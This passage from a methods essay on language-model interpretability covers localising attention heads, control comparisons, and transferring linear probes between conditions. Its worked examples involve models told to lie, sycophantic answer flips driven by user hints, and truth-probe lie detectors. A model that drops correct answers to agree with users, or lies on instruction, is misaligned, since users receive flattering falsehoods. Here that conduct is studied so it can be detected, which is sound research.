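A fixed matrix converts this into the list that the head adds to the residual stream. The researcher can record the weights, the size of the output (its length as a vector) or its direction.

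Attention weights are the easiest to read, but they leave out the value vectors. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt, called an attention sink, whose value vector is often close to zero. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a first token with a value vector of length 0.01, and 0.1 to a name with a value vector of length 5. The first token contributes 0.009 to the output and the name contributes 0.5, so someone looking only at the weights would wrongly conclude that the head mostly copies the first token. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the deeper layers of three models, ablating a single head tended to have less effect the more that head attended to the first token.

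The size of a head's output is a better guide to whether the head is active than its attention to the first token. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models. They set the outputs of the heads each method picked out to zero and tested whether the model still did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A head's output size relative to the average for its layer was the best guide in eight models and among the best three in 13. On average, more than 12% of heads could be switched off while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. A score based only on attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

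A further problem with measuring attention to one chosen token is that a head may attend to it for a reason other than the one being tested. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B." Some heads attend strongly to the letter B, but this doesn't establish that they read the hint. The letter also appears in the list of options, and a head may attend to it there because the model is about to answer B. On prompts without a hint, these heads attended most to a given wrong letter on 22–47% of the items that the model answered with that letter, and on only 4% of the items it answered correctly. Gupta and colleagues therefore treat this measure as descriptive.

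The direction of a head's output gives some information about what the head writes. The outputs (3, 4) and (−5, 0) both have length 5, but their dot products with the direction (0.6, 0.8) are 5 and −3. In the lookup example, the researcher could build the reference direction the same way as a concept vector, from a head's outputs on honest prompts with relevant and irrelevant documents. The recordings should then use different questions from the ones used to build the direction. A low dot product may mean that the head is writing little or that it is writing something else, so output size is also worth recording.

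### Token, normalisation and baseline

The simplest way to make the last token comparable is to end every prompt with the same words. For example, the researcher can put the instruction to lie at the start and end both the honest and the lying prompts with "Answer:". Averaging over all tokens measures something different. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B for their small outputs, the lists based on the last token and on the average over tokens had a Jaccard index of 0.58, the highest for any pair of their twelve scores.

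Prompt length also needs to match across conditions, especially when recording attention. Because attention weights sum to one, a head that spreads them evenly gives a 50-token document half of its attention in a 100-token prompt and a third in a 150-token prompt. If an instruction to lie adds those 50 tokens, the drop could be mistaken for an effect of what the instruction says.

Raw sizes are hard to compare across layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. Dividing a head's output size by its layer's average fixes this, but the result then also depends on the other heads. If a head's output stays at 4 while the layer average rises from 2 to 4, its normalised size falls from 2 to 1. Each head's output size can instead be normalised by subtracting its own average on neutral text and dividing by its standard deviation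 there. This removes the dependence on other heads but exaggerates small changes in heads that are normally steady. Reporting the raw values beside the normalised ones lets readers see whether a change comes from the head's output or from the normalisation.

The baseline determines what counts as no response. In *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) played sounds to people while showing them unrelated videos. The speech region did not respond more to speech than to videos of bodies. Most of the sounds played with the videos contained speech, so the baseline for the videos was high. An "irrelevant" document can raise the baseline in a language model in the same way if it mentions the subject of the question in passing.

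### Which explanation each control removes

Suppose the twelve lookup heads respond strongly on lying prompts. Five comparisons test different explanations for this.

| Comparison | Explanation it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched control heads | any heads of this size in these layers would respond | the matched heads may share the function |
| Lowest-ranked heads | the localiser's ranking is unrelated to the response | many of these heads may be idle |
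| Heads from a localiser for another function | any heads that a task engages would respond | the two lists may overlap |
| Neutral inputs in the recording condition | the heads respond to the instruction or format | "neutral" inputs may still call on the function |
| Selecting on lying prompts and recording on honest ones | the response changed only because the heads were chosen to suit honest prompts | requires a localiser that works in both conditions |

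To build a matched set, the researcher replaces each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer whose output size on neutral text is similar. Including heads that just missed the cut-off makes the control too strict, since they may belong to the same mechanism, but excluding them makes it somewhat too lenient. Reporting the result both ways takes almost no extra work. Drawing many matched sets is better than drawing one because it shows how much the comparison depends on which heads were available.

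The lowest-ranked heads make a weaker control, because almost any active head will respond more than an inactive one. If the scores are signed, the bottom of the list also contains heads that respond more to the control inputs, so heads with scores near zero are a better choice. A graded comparison, such as between heads ranked 1–12, 13–50 and 51–200, uses more of the ranking. Marvi and colleagues did this with voxels. They started with each person's most selective voxels, added less selective ones one at a time, and found that selectivity in held-out runs fell as the region grew. A steady decline in response across the groups of heads would be good evidence that the localiser score predicts the response in the new condition.

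To test specificity, a researcher can also record components selected with a localiser for another function. Marvi and colleagues used an arithmetic contrast to find regions that respond to many demanding tasks. These regions responded strongly to spoken arithmetic but barely above baseline to stories and speech sounds. The speech-sound tasks were at least as hard as the arithmetic, so difficulty alone can't explain the regions' response to arithmetic. In the lying study, the researcher might also record heads selected for subject–verb agreement. If those heads respond to the instruction to lie as much as the lookup heads do, the lookup heads' response probably has little to do with looking things up.

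A neutral input keeps the format of the recording condition but removes the need for the function. For example, the prompt could still tell the model to answer falsely but ask whether a printed word contains the letter "e". If the lookup heads respond just as much to this prompt, they may be responding to the instruction.

### A two-by-two example

These are invented numbers for prompts that tell the model to lie. Each is the share of the last token's attention that falls on the document, averaged over heads and excluding attention to the prompt's first token. Relevant documents are the target inputs, and irrelevant documents of the same length are the controls.

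| | Target inputs | Control inputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localised heads | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Matched heads | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The 0.62 on its own could mean that these heads attend to any document. Subtracting the 0.41 removes that possibility and leaves 0.21. But matched heads also attend more to relevant documents, by 0.05, perhaps because a relevant document repeats words from the question. Subtracting this too leaves

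(0.62 − 0.41) − (0.35 − 0.30) = 0.21 − 0.05 = 0.16

The calculation assumes that whatever raised the matched heads' scores by 0.05 would have raised the localised heads' scores by the same amount. This is easier to defend when both sets start from similar levels. If the matched heads had risen from 0.03 to 0.06, the difference between the differences would be 0.18, but the matched heads would have doubled their attention while the localised heads raised theirs by only about half. Which set responded more would then depend on whether the researcher subtracts or divides. In the table, the localised heads rose more on both measures, by 0.21 (51%) compared with 0.05 (17%) for the matched heads.

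To estimate the uncertainty due to the choice of questions, the researcher can calculate all four numbers for each question, combine them into one difference of differences, and average within templates before finding the standard error. To account for the choice of comparison heads, the researcher can draw 1,000 matched sets and count how many show a difference of 0.21 or more.

This doesn't yet show whether lying changed anything. If the same calculation on fresh honest prompts gives 0.24, the effect when the model lies is two-thirds as large. Lying may have weakened the response, or the heads may simply be better suited to the kind of prompt used to select them.

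### Crossing selection with measurement

Marvi and colleagues tested a new 14-minute localiser for 14 brain regions against the standard ones, which take about four times as long. They scanned 20 people on both. For each region, they used either the new localiser or the standard one to pick the 10% of voxels in a predefined zone that responded most selectively. They then measured those voxels in held-out runs of both localisers. Selectivity is the response to the region's preferred input, such as faces, minus the response to a non-preferred one, such as objects.

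The localiser used to define a region made no detectable difference to its selectivity, either on average (p = 0.86) or in any of the 14 regions. The localiser used to measure the response affected selectivity in some regions. With the new localiser, one face region was less selective and two scene regions were more selective. The increase in the scene regions is probably because Marvi and colleagues chose scene videos that had produced especially strong responses in an earlier study.

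Their analysis also found a strong interaction (p = 7 × 10⁻¹²), meaning that selectivity depended on whether the same localiser had both defined the regions and measured them. The sums of squares imply an average selectivity of about 1.0 in one case and 0.6 in the other. Presumably regions were more selective when measured with the localiser that had defined them, since two halves of one localiser also agreed on more voxels than two different localisers did. Sampling error from the selection runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because the measurements came from separate runs. More likely, each localiser picks the voxels that best suit its own pictures and tasks. Agreement was lowest for words and bodies, which one localiser showed in colour videos and the other as plain text and line drawings.

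Heads selected on honest prompts may similarly score lower on lying prompts even if the model looks up facts equally well in both. Selecting a second list on lying prompts and measuring both lists in both conditions, on fresh questions, separates the possibilities. Here are two invented outcomes, using the difference of differences from the previous example:

| Outcome | Heads selected on | Measured on honest prompts | Measured on lying prompts |
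|---|---|---|---|
| Each list suits its own condition | honest prompts | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| | lying prompts | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lying weakens the response | honest prompts | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| | lying prompts | 0.22 | 0.15 |

A study that used only the honest list would show a fall from 0.24 to 0.16 in both cases. The second list can also reveal heads that take over the function when the model lies.

### *Many Biases, One Circuit*

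Gupta and colleagues used several of these comparisons to ask whether different cues work through the same heads, and whether assistant training creates those heads. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue pointing to a wrong option. The cue could be a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or a worked example with the wrong answer. A flip is when a model answers correctly without the cue but gives the cued answer with it.

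To select heads, they patched each head in a band of middle and late layers with its last-token output from the uncued prompt and counted how many flipped answers became correct again. Patching the eight best heads together on other flips reversed 92% of them in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight reversed only 44%, so the mechanism there seems to involve more heads.

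Selection and measurement were not fully separate. In Llama, the team also used 20% of the test flips to select the heads. This overlap can't have mattered much, because even if patching had reversed every reused flip, it must still have reversed 90% of the others. A test flip could also share its question with a selection flip that used a different cue. For Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the team extended the band of layers after seeing the first rankings.

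In a stricter test, Gupta and colleagues ranked heads on only three of the four cue types, then patched the top eight on flips caused by the fourth.

| Cue left out of selection | Flips reversed, Llama-3.1-8B | Flips reversed, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90% | 75% |
| Fake earlier answer | 98% | 60% |
| Irrelevant fact | 81% | 69% |
| Wrong worked example | 93% | 69% |

Random sets reversed 1–6% on average. Each of the eight figures for the circuit's heads comes from only 32 to 40 flips, but all are far above those for random sets, and the two best heads in Llama were the same whichever cue was missing. This is good evidence that the heads do something common to the four cues, at least in multiple-choice questions. On open questions, the circuit's heads reversed 16% of flips in Gemma-2-2B, where random sets reached 7%. In Llama, they did barely better than random sets.

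The team also labelled heads by attention. A "reader" attends most often to the cued letter. A "writer" reverses many flips when patched but usually attends elsewhere. Only one of the nine readers they list for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B was among the eight heads selected by patching in its model. Most of these readers reversed almost no flips when patched alone. A researcher who selected heads by their attention to the hint would have recorded mostly different heads.

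### Another version of the model as the second condition

The second part of the study treats a base model and the assistant trained from it as two conditions. An attention head has the same layer and index in both models, but training may have changed its weights and the activations it receives from earlier layers.

Prompt format is a serious confound here. Assistant models normally receive prompts in a chat format, with markers around each speaker's turn, and base models may never have learned this format. Gupta and colleagues compared base and assistant models in both formats, using only questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue. The table gives the percentage of those questions on which each version flipped.

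| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, assistant | Chat format, base | Chat format, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70 | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 | 25 | 2 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 58 | 0 | 48 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51 | 19 | 46 | 15 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25 | 8 | 21 | 15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33 | 43 | 19 | 77 |

In chat format, assistant training seems to make four of the six models much more suggestible. In plain text, two of those four become less suggestible and Gemma-2-2B shows no significant change. The base models rarely answer correctly in chat format, so they have few correct answers that could flip, and the chat comparisons for these four models use only 31 to 51 questions. OLMo-2-7B is the only model that flips more after training in both formats, and its increase in plain text is no longer significant when the team scores the generated text instead of the probabilities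 of the option letters.

A control with neutral text suggests that the chat format matters. Putting eight unrelated exchanges before the question made the Llama base model flip its answer on 19 of 41 questions that it answered correctly under both versions of the text when the exchanges were written as chat turns, and on none when they were written as plain questions and answers. The team chose this comparison afterwards, and the 41 questions were variations on only 11.

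Attention and patching both suggest that the base model uses the same heads. In plain text, its strongest reader ranked first or second for attention to the cued letter among the heads in a fixed band of layers. Attention is weak evidence, for the reasons already given, and patching gives stronger evidence. In the base model with the eight chat turns, patching six heads found in the assistant model reversed 53% of flips. Patching only the three writers reversed 48%, and patching only the three readers reversed 2%. Some of the test questions had also helped select the heads, but patching random sets of six heads reversed at most 7%.

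A little training had the same effect as the chat turns. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama base model on 200 general assistant examples that contained no cues. It then gave the cued answer on 86–94% of a set of prompts that had caused flips in another assistant model. A model trained on 939,000 examples did so on 80%. Eight heads selected in the ready-made assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also worked in the newly trained models. Patching them reversed 54–73% of these models' flips, while patching random sets of heads reversed at most 3%.

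Next, they copied the base model's query and output weights, which govern what a head attends to and what it outputs, into six heads of the large-data assistant model. The assistant model then gave the cued answer on 81–82% of prompts, about the same as before. Copying the assistant model's first twelve layers into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%. The difference between the versions therefore seems to come mostly from the heads' inputs, although they did not copy all of the heads' weights.

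In two families of models with public checkpoints, Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints from just before and after the final reinforcement-learning stage. The cue's effect on the probability of the wrong answer rose in 12 of 13 tests. In the two models they examined most closely, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the readers' attention to the cued letter rose too. But adjusting attention to the cue at the three readers alone, to match the other checkpoint, didn't move the behaviour towards that checkpoint in Tulu and moved it about 36% of the way in OLMo. Swapping the attention patterns of the six layers just below the readers moved it 61–73% of the way. A study that recorded only the readers would have detected the change but wrongly attributed it to the readers becoming more sensitive.

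In Tulu, swapping either of two random sets of layers moved the behaviour 63–74% of the way, as far as swapping the chosen layers did. Both random sets contained layer 17, which holds the main writer. Gupta and colleagues noticed this afterwards and drew 20 new sets for each model without any circuit layers, all of which had less than half that effect. The exclusion is reasonable, but the new control shows only that layers outside the circuit don't matter much, not that the six chosen layers are special. The paper lists the original random-layer control among thirteen rules set in advance that its results did not meet.

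One of the smaller results bears on whether to keep a list fixed. In each of 15 checkpoints, the team found the head that attended most to the cue, and its attention to the cued letter correlated with flipping at 0.96. When they instead chose the head once in each base model and kept it, the correlation across 10 checkpoints was −0.47. Both numbers are weak evidence. With ten checkpoints, −0.47 has a p-value of about 0.17. The 0.96 comes mostly from the gap between base and trained models, falls to 0.58 among trained models alone, and partly reflects the answer the model is about to give. Still, the choice of method matters, because a fixed head shows what happened to that component, while a newly chosen one shows whether any head in the band now behaves that way.

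Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, are more pessimistic about fixed lists. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and judging sentiment, and recalculated the circuit for each task throughout training. Their circuit distance adds up how much the effect of every connection has changed:

distance = Σ |effect before − effect after|

The distance grew even for a task the model already did well, and it was consistently larger for attention than for feed-forward networks. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits found in the current model can't reliably guide later changes to it.

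The measure may somewhat overstate migration. Because it adds absolute changes over all connections, many small changes can produce a large distance even when the top heads stay the same. Sampling error also increases the distance, and the effects of attention connections were also the less consistent ones when Chen and colleagues compared two samples from the same model. Other measures can miss migration. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely changed the distribution of their attention scores, but that distribution would also stay the same if two heads swapped roles.

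The researcher should rerun the localiser in the new version, on fresh questions and in a format that both versions can process. If most of the original heads rank near the top again, recording from them is reasonable. Otherwise, the researcher needs to report both lists of heads.

### Separately trained models

Head addresses don't carry over between separately trained models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* proposes five ways in which components of such models might still correspond:

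| Kind of correspondence | What the two components share |
|---|---|
| Functional | they meet the same functional definition |
| Developmental | they appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | they are in similar layers, counted absolutely or as a fraction of depth |
| Relational | they connect to other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

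The paper tested two of these on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs at each of four model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at similar times across the models, usually after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest such head across all the models. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest models, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A finding that "models of this kind develop such a head early" could therefore carry over when "the head is in layer 3" does not. The paper measured only where the heads attended, so it did not establish that they have the same function.

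Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads by attention pattern instead of head number. They trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small model designs. For each head in one copy, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each other copy, measured by the cosine similarity of their attention weights on 100 prompts, and averaged these scores. Middle layers were generally the least stable. In an eight-layer model, the average was about 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5.

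Early layers may match better partly because their heads are more alike. Several heads in an early layer might be good matches, whereas heads in the middle layers differed most from their neighbours, so a good match there requires finding one particular head. Taking the best match from several candidates also raises every score somewhat. Still, Gupta and colleagues found most of their circuits in the middle layers, so the kind of heads that two-condition studies record may be among the hardest to match. Similarity also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so a match found on short prompts may not hold on a page of text.

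Running the same localiser on each model, with the same prompts, score and cut-off, identifies heads that correspond by the localiser's definition. Comparing their layers, when they appear in training and how they respond to the controls can then show how similar they are in other respects.

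## Carrying a probe from one condition to another

A head can respond equally strongly in two conditions and still carry different information in each. To compare the information, a researcher can train a probe on the head's activations in the localising condition, A, and apply it unchanged in the recording condition, B. Neuroscientists call this cross-classification or cross-decoding.

### The procedure

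Suppose A contains plain statements, B contains statements that follow an instruction to lie, and the label is whether the statement is true. For heads selected beforehand, the researcher would:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations from part of A.
2. Test it on the rest of A, to check that it works at all.
3. Freeze it and test it in B, on statements that the training data did not include.
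4. Train a second probe on part of B and test it on the same B statements as the frozen one.

From an activation h, the probe calculates a score

z = w · h + b

and predicts "true" if z is above zero. The weights w set a direction in the space of activations, and b sets the threshold along it. Freezing the probe means keeping both.

The result of step 3 means little without step 4, which is easy to skip. If the frozen probe gets 60% right in B and the probe trained in B gets 62%, the head carries little information about truth in B that a linear probe can use. If the probe trained in B gets 95% instead, the head carries the information but the frozen probe can't decode it.

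Even a probe trained in B may do worse than one trained in A because B's inputs contain less information. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, then applied them to data with noisier individual results. The share of variation in one key quantity that a probe could explain fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the maximum share that could be explained from the inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the networks had lost almost none of the information still available in the inputs.

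The researcher should choose the layer and token position without looking at the transfer scores, since the best of 30 layers will score well partly by chance. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) follows this rule with probes that detect negation in four languages. It picks one layer and token position for each model, based on the probes' accuracy within each language, then tests each language's probe on the other languages. The probes transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of languages.

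### A shift and a rotation

Frozen probes fail in two main ways. You can't distinguish them from accuracy alone, but you can if you also measure the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking.

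Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, each varying with a standard deviation of 0.5 among statements of the same kind. In A, false statements average (−1, 0) and true ones average (1, 0), so the probe reads the first number and puts its threshold at zero. Here is how it does on equal numbers of true and false statements if the averages change in B:

| Change in B | Average for false | Average for true | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUROC | Probe trained in B, accuracy |
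|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 98% | 0.998 | 98% |
| Shift by 3 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 50% | 0.998 | 98% |
| Rotation by 60° | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0.5, 0.87) | 84% | 0.92 | 98% |
| Rotation by 90° | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | 50% | 0.50 | 98% |
| Rotation by 180° | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2% | 0.002 | 98% |

After the shift, almost every statement scores above zero, so the probe labels almost all of them true and its accuracy is 50%. The scores still rank true statements above false ones as well as they did in A. A new prompt format could cause such a shift by adding the same amount to every activation. After the 90-degree rotation, accuracy is also 50%, but the ranking is at chance because true and false statements differ only in the second number, which the probe does not use.

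Subtracting B's average score from each score in B corrects a shift without using any labels. In the example the average is 3, which is halfway between the two groups. This works only if true and false statements are about equally common. If 90% of the statements in B are false, the average is 2.2, and the recentred probe classifies about a third of the false statements as true. Recentring also weakens the claim, since only the direction has transferred. Anyone who wants to use the probe as a lie detector on single prompts needs the threshold to transfer as well.

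AUROC can mislead when B mixes templates whose scores shift by different amounts. Suppose false and true statements average 2 and 4 in one template, and 5 and 7 in another. False statements in the second template then outscore true statements in the first. If there is no spread around these averages, AUROC is 1 within each template but 0.75 across the pooled templates. Calculating AUROC for each template and then averaging the results is safer.

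### Results below chance

An AUROC far below chance shows that the probe's direction separates the classes in B, but with the labels reversed. Reversing the sign of the probe's scores would turn an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9. However, the researcher needs labels from B to know that the sign should be reversed, so the corrected probe is no longer frozen.

Accuracy below 50% is weaker evidence of a reversal than a low AUROC. If 80% of the statements in B are false and a shift makes the probe classify every statement as true, its accuracy is 20% even if it still scores every true statement above every false one, which gives an AUROC of 1.

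Wording alone can produce a reversal, without any representation of truth. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of statements that one number is larger than another, with no language model involved, and it got 0% right on statements that one number is smaller than another. The cues it had learned, presumably which number words came first, predict the opposite label when "larger" becomes "smaller". Probes that Marks and Tegmark had published in 2023 scored 7% on the same transfer in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B. The probe that scored 7% may have been reading the numbers instead of the truth of the comparison.

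Reusing items can also cause a reversal. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets pairs cities with countries, and another repeats every pairing with "not" inserted and the label reversed. A wording classifier that had memorised some pairings from the first dataset got them wrong in the second and scored 35%.

### Why success is also ambiguous

A frozen probe that works in B may have found a surface feature that the two conditions share. Garg proposes a "transfer floor" to check for this, which is the score of a classifier that sees only the text, trained on A and tested on B in the same way as the probe. Some of the earlier results on truth pass this check easily:

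| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |

Within each of the two number datasets, a text classifier scores 97–99% from wording alone, so a high probe score there is very weak evidence that the probe detects anything else. Transfer between dissimilar datasets is a better test because the cues that work in one are mostly useless in the other. However, a stronger text classifier might find cues that Garg's missed, which would raise the baseline a probe has to beat.

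A flexible probe can also learn to do a task from the activations, rather than decode an answer the network has already computed. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to address this. The researcher assigns each item a fixed random label and trains the same kind of probe on the same activations. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real labels minus its score on the random ones. In a two-condition study, a researcher could give each city a random label, train the probe in condition A and test it on the same cities in condition B. If that probe beats chance, the real one may have transferred by recognising cities.

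When the test items are new, memorised labels don't help, and the control mainly measures how much a probe gains by guessing common answers, which can still be a lot. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes to predict an object's colour from the activations of six models, and counted a prediction as correct if the true colour was among the probe's ten likeliest answers. The probes scored 82–88%. Probes trained on shuffled colours scored 88–99%, because there are so few colour words that a probe can ignore the object and list the common ones.

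None of these controls shows that the same parts of the network carry the information in both conditions. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, demonstrated the problem in the primary visual cortex, where earlier research had established that the coding of position depends on orientation. They scanned five people looking at striped patterns in four positions and four orientations. They trained a linear classifier to tell two positions apart using stripes at one orientation, then tested it on the other orientations. Accuracy was very high for every person, which would usually be taken to mean that this brain area represents position independently of orientation, but that conclusion is false.

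The classifier succeeded because each voxel adds up the activity of many cells. If the cells that respond to vertical stripes at one position lie in the same voxels as those that respond to horizontal stripes there, the voxels' activity looks similar in both cases. Soto and Narasiwodeyar also simulated two separate populations of cells, each active in only one context. When voxels mixed the two populations in similar proportions, cross-classification wrongly indicated a shared representation almost every time. It still did so about 30% of the time when the proportions differed widely.

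Soto and Narasiwodeyar also use algebra to argue that the problem is common. With ten types of cell in each context, a voxel's response depends on 20 weights. For four stimuli to produce the same response in both contexts, those weights must satisfy four equations, which leaves 16 of 20 dimensions free. They take this to mean that most possible measurements would mislead. That doesn't follow, since randomly chosen weights would almost never satisfy four equations exactly, and the simulation of separate populations is better evidence. The algebra does support their advice to use many stimulus values, because each value adds an equation and a true/false label has only two values.

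Their remedy is to add a test of the opposite hypothesis, that nothing changes between the conditions. One version checks whether accuracy drops. A more sensitive version, the decoding separability test, compares the full distribution of the classifier's scores for the same stimulus in both contexts. The two results together give a more cautious reading:

| | No significant change between conditions | Significant change between conditions |
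|---|---|---|
| Transfer above chance | representation probably similar | inconclusive |
| Transfer not above chance | inconclusive | representation probably different |

For position, accuracy did not drop significantly in any participant, but the distributions of scores differed in 17 of 20 analyses. Accuracy alone would therefore have led to a false conclusion, while comparing the distributions as well leads to no conclusion. The comparison of distributions needs care with language models. Over thousands of prompts even a trivial shift will be statistically significant, so the size of the change is more useful than its p-value.

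Soto and Narasiwodeyar link the problem to indirect or aggregate measurements. A researcher can record a single head exactly, but the residual stream is an aggregate. Suppose one head writes +1 along some direction for true statements in A and nothing in B, while another head writes +1 along the same direction for true statements in B and nothing in A. A probe on the residual stream will transfer perfectly, and only probing each head separately would show that neither writes the signal in both conditions. Even one head's output is a sum over tokens, so the head could take the same information from the document in A and from the instruction in B.

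Training in B and testing in A is also worthwhile, because a probe may transfer better one way than the other. Suppose true and false statements average ±(1, 3) in A and ±(1, 0) in B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. A probe trained in A relies mostly on the second coordinate, which is only noise in B, so its AUROC there is 0.67. A probe trained in B uses only the first coordinate and reaches 0.92 in A.

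Brain researchers have seen a similar asymmetry. Dalski, Kovács and Ambrus (2022), in *No semantic information is necessary to evoke general neural signatures*, describe an earlier analysis of how the brain responds to familiar faces. Classifiers trained on participants who had met the people pictured did not work on participants who had only sorted photographs of them, but training on the sorters and testing on the other group gave a weak but significant result. The new study trained classifiers on 23 participants who had met the people pictured and tested them on 42 sorters doing a more demanding matching task. These classifiers could decode familiarity when both photographs showed the same sorted person, so the earlier failure may have come from a weak signal in the test data.

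### Probes for truth

Researchers have tested transfer most thoroughly with probes that predict whether a statement is true. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported that classifiers could separate true from false statements using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that these classifiers failed on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark reported linear directions that transferred across topics and sentence structures. In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negated statements by proposing two directions instead of one.

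Let g be how far true and false statements differ along a general truth direction, and p how far they differ along a direction whose sign depends on whether the sentence is negated. The difference between true and false is then (g, p) for plain statements and (g, −p) for negated ones. A probe trained on plain statements has weights proportional to (g, p) in the simplest case, so on negated statements it separates the classes by an amount proportional to

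g × g + p × (−p) = g² − p²

The probe ranks negated statements backwards if p is larger than g, and performs at chance if the two are equal. The equal case is the 90-degree rotation again, but a shared direction still exists, because a probe that used only the first number would work on both kinds of statement.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked the general and sign-changing truth directions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and it worked well only from the middle layers onwards. At layer 7, the sign-changing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about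 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Researchers who probed different layers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

Probes also transferred poorly when statements required counting. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city statements. The information was therefore present, but mostly in a form that the first probe couldn't detect. The harder statements were also longer, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

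Changing the prompt also changed the probe direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probe directions were nearly perpendicular in some layers, and transfer between the conditions dropped sharply in certain layers. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned probes, so the change probably came from asking for an evaluation. In a two-condition study, an instruction to lie could therefore change the direction simply because it is an instruction.

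Other recent results are mixed, and they depend partly on how transfer is measured. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe, but it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success. By that standard, the AUROC of 0.57 for counting would pass. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of probes for different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that transfer succeeded only between aligned probes. In the two-number example, however, a 60-degree rotation, which is a cosine of 0.5, still left an AUROC of 0.92. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that negation and a change of corpus break truth probes, while a change of register, such as from technical to plain language,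 mostly doesn't.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the successes and failures. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, though these results are slightly inflated because the team chose the layer by its transfer performance on those same five sets. But the probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user.

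The probes did little better when trained on a set in which the model was told to play a dishonest person, so that true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on that set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It scored below chance partly because "honest" in that set means literally false.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on every one. They conclude that general truth directions exist even where transfer between pairs fails, as in the negation example, but recognise that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones. Joint training can succeed without any shared feature. If truth shows up only in the first number in condition A and only in the second in condition B, a probe that adds the two works in both. A stricter test would be to train on all conditions but one and test on the one left out.

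They also found a way to predict which probes would transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, including thousands in which activations barely vary. Their alternative weights dimensions by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

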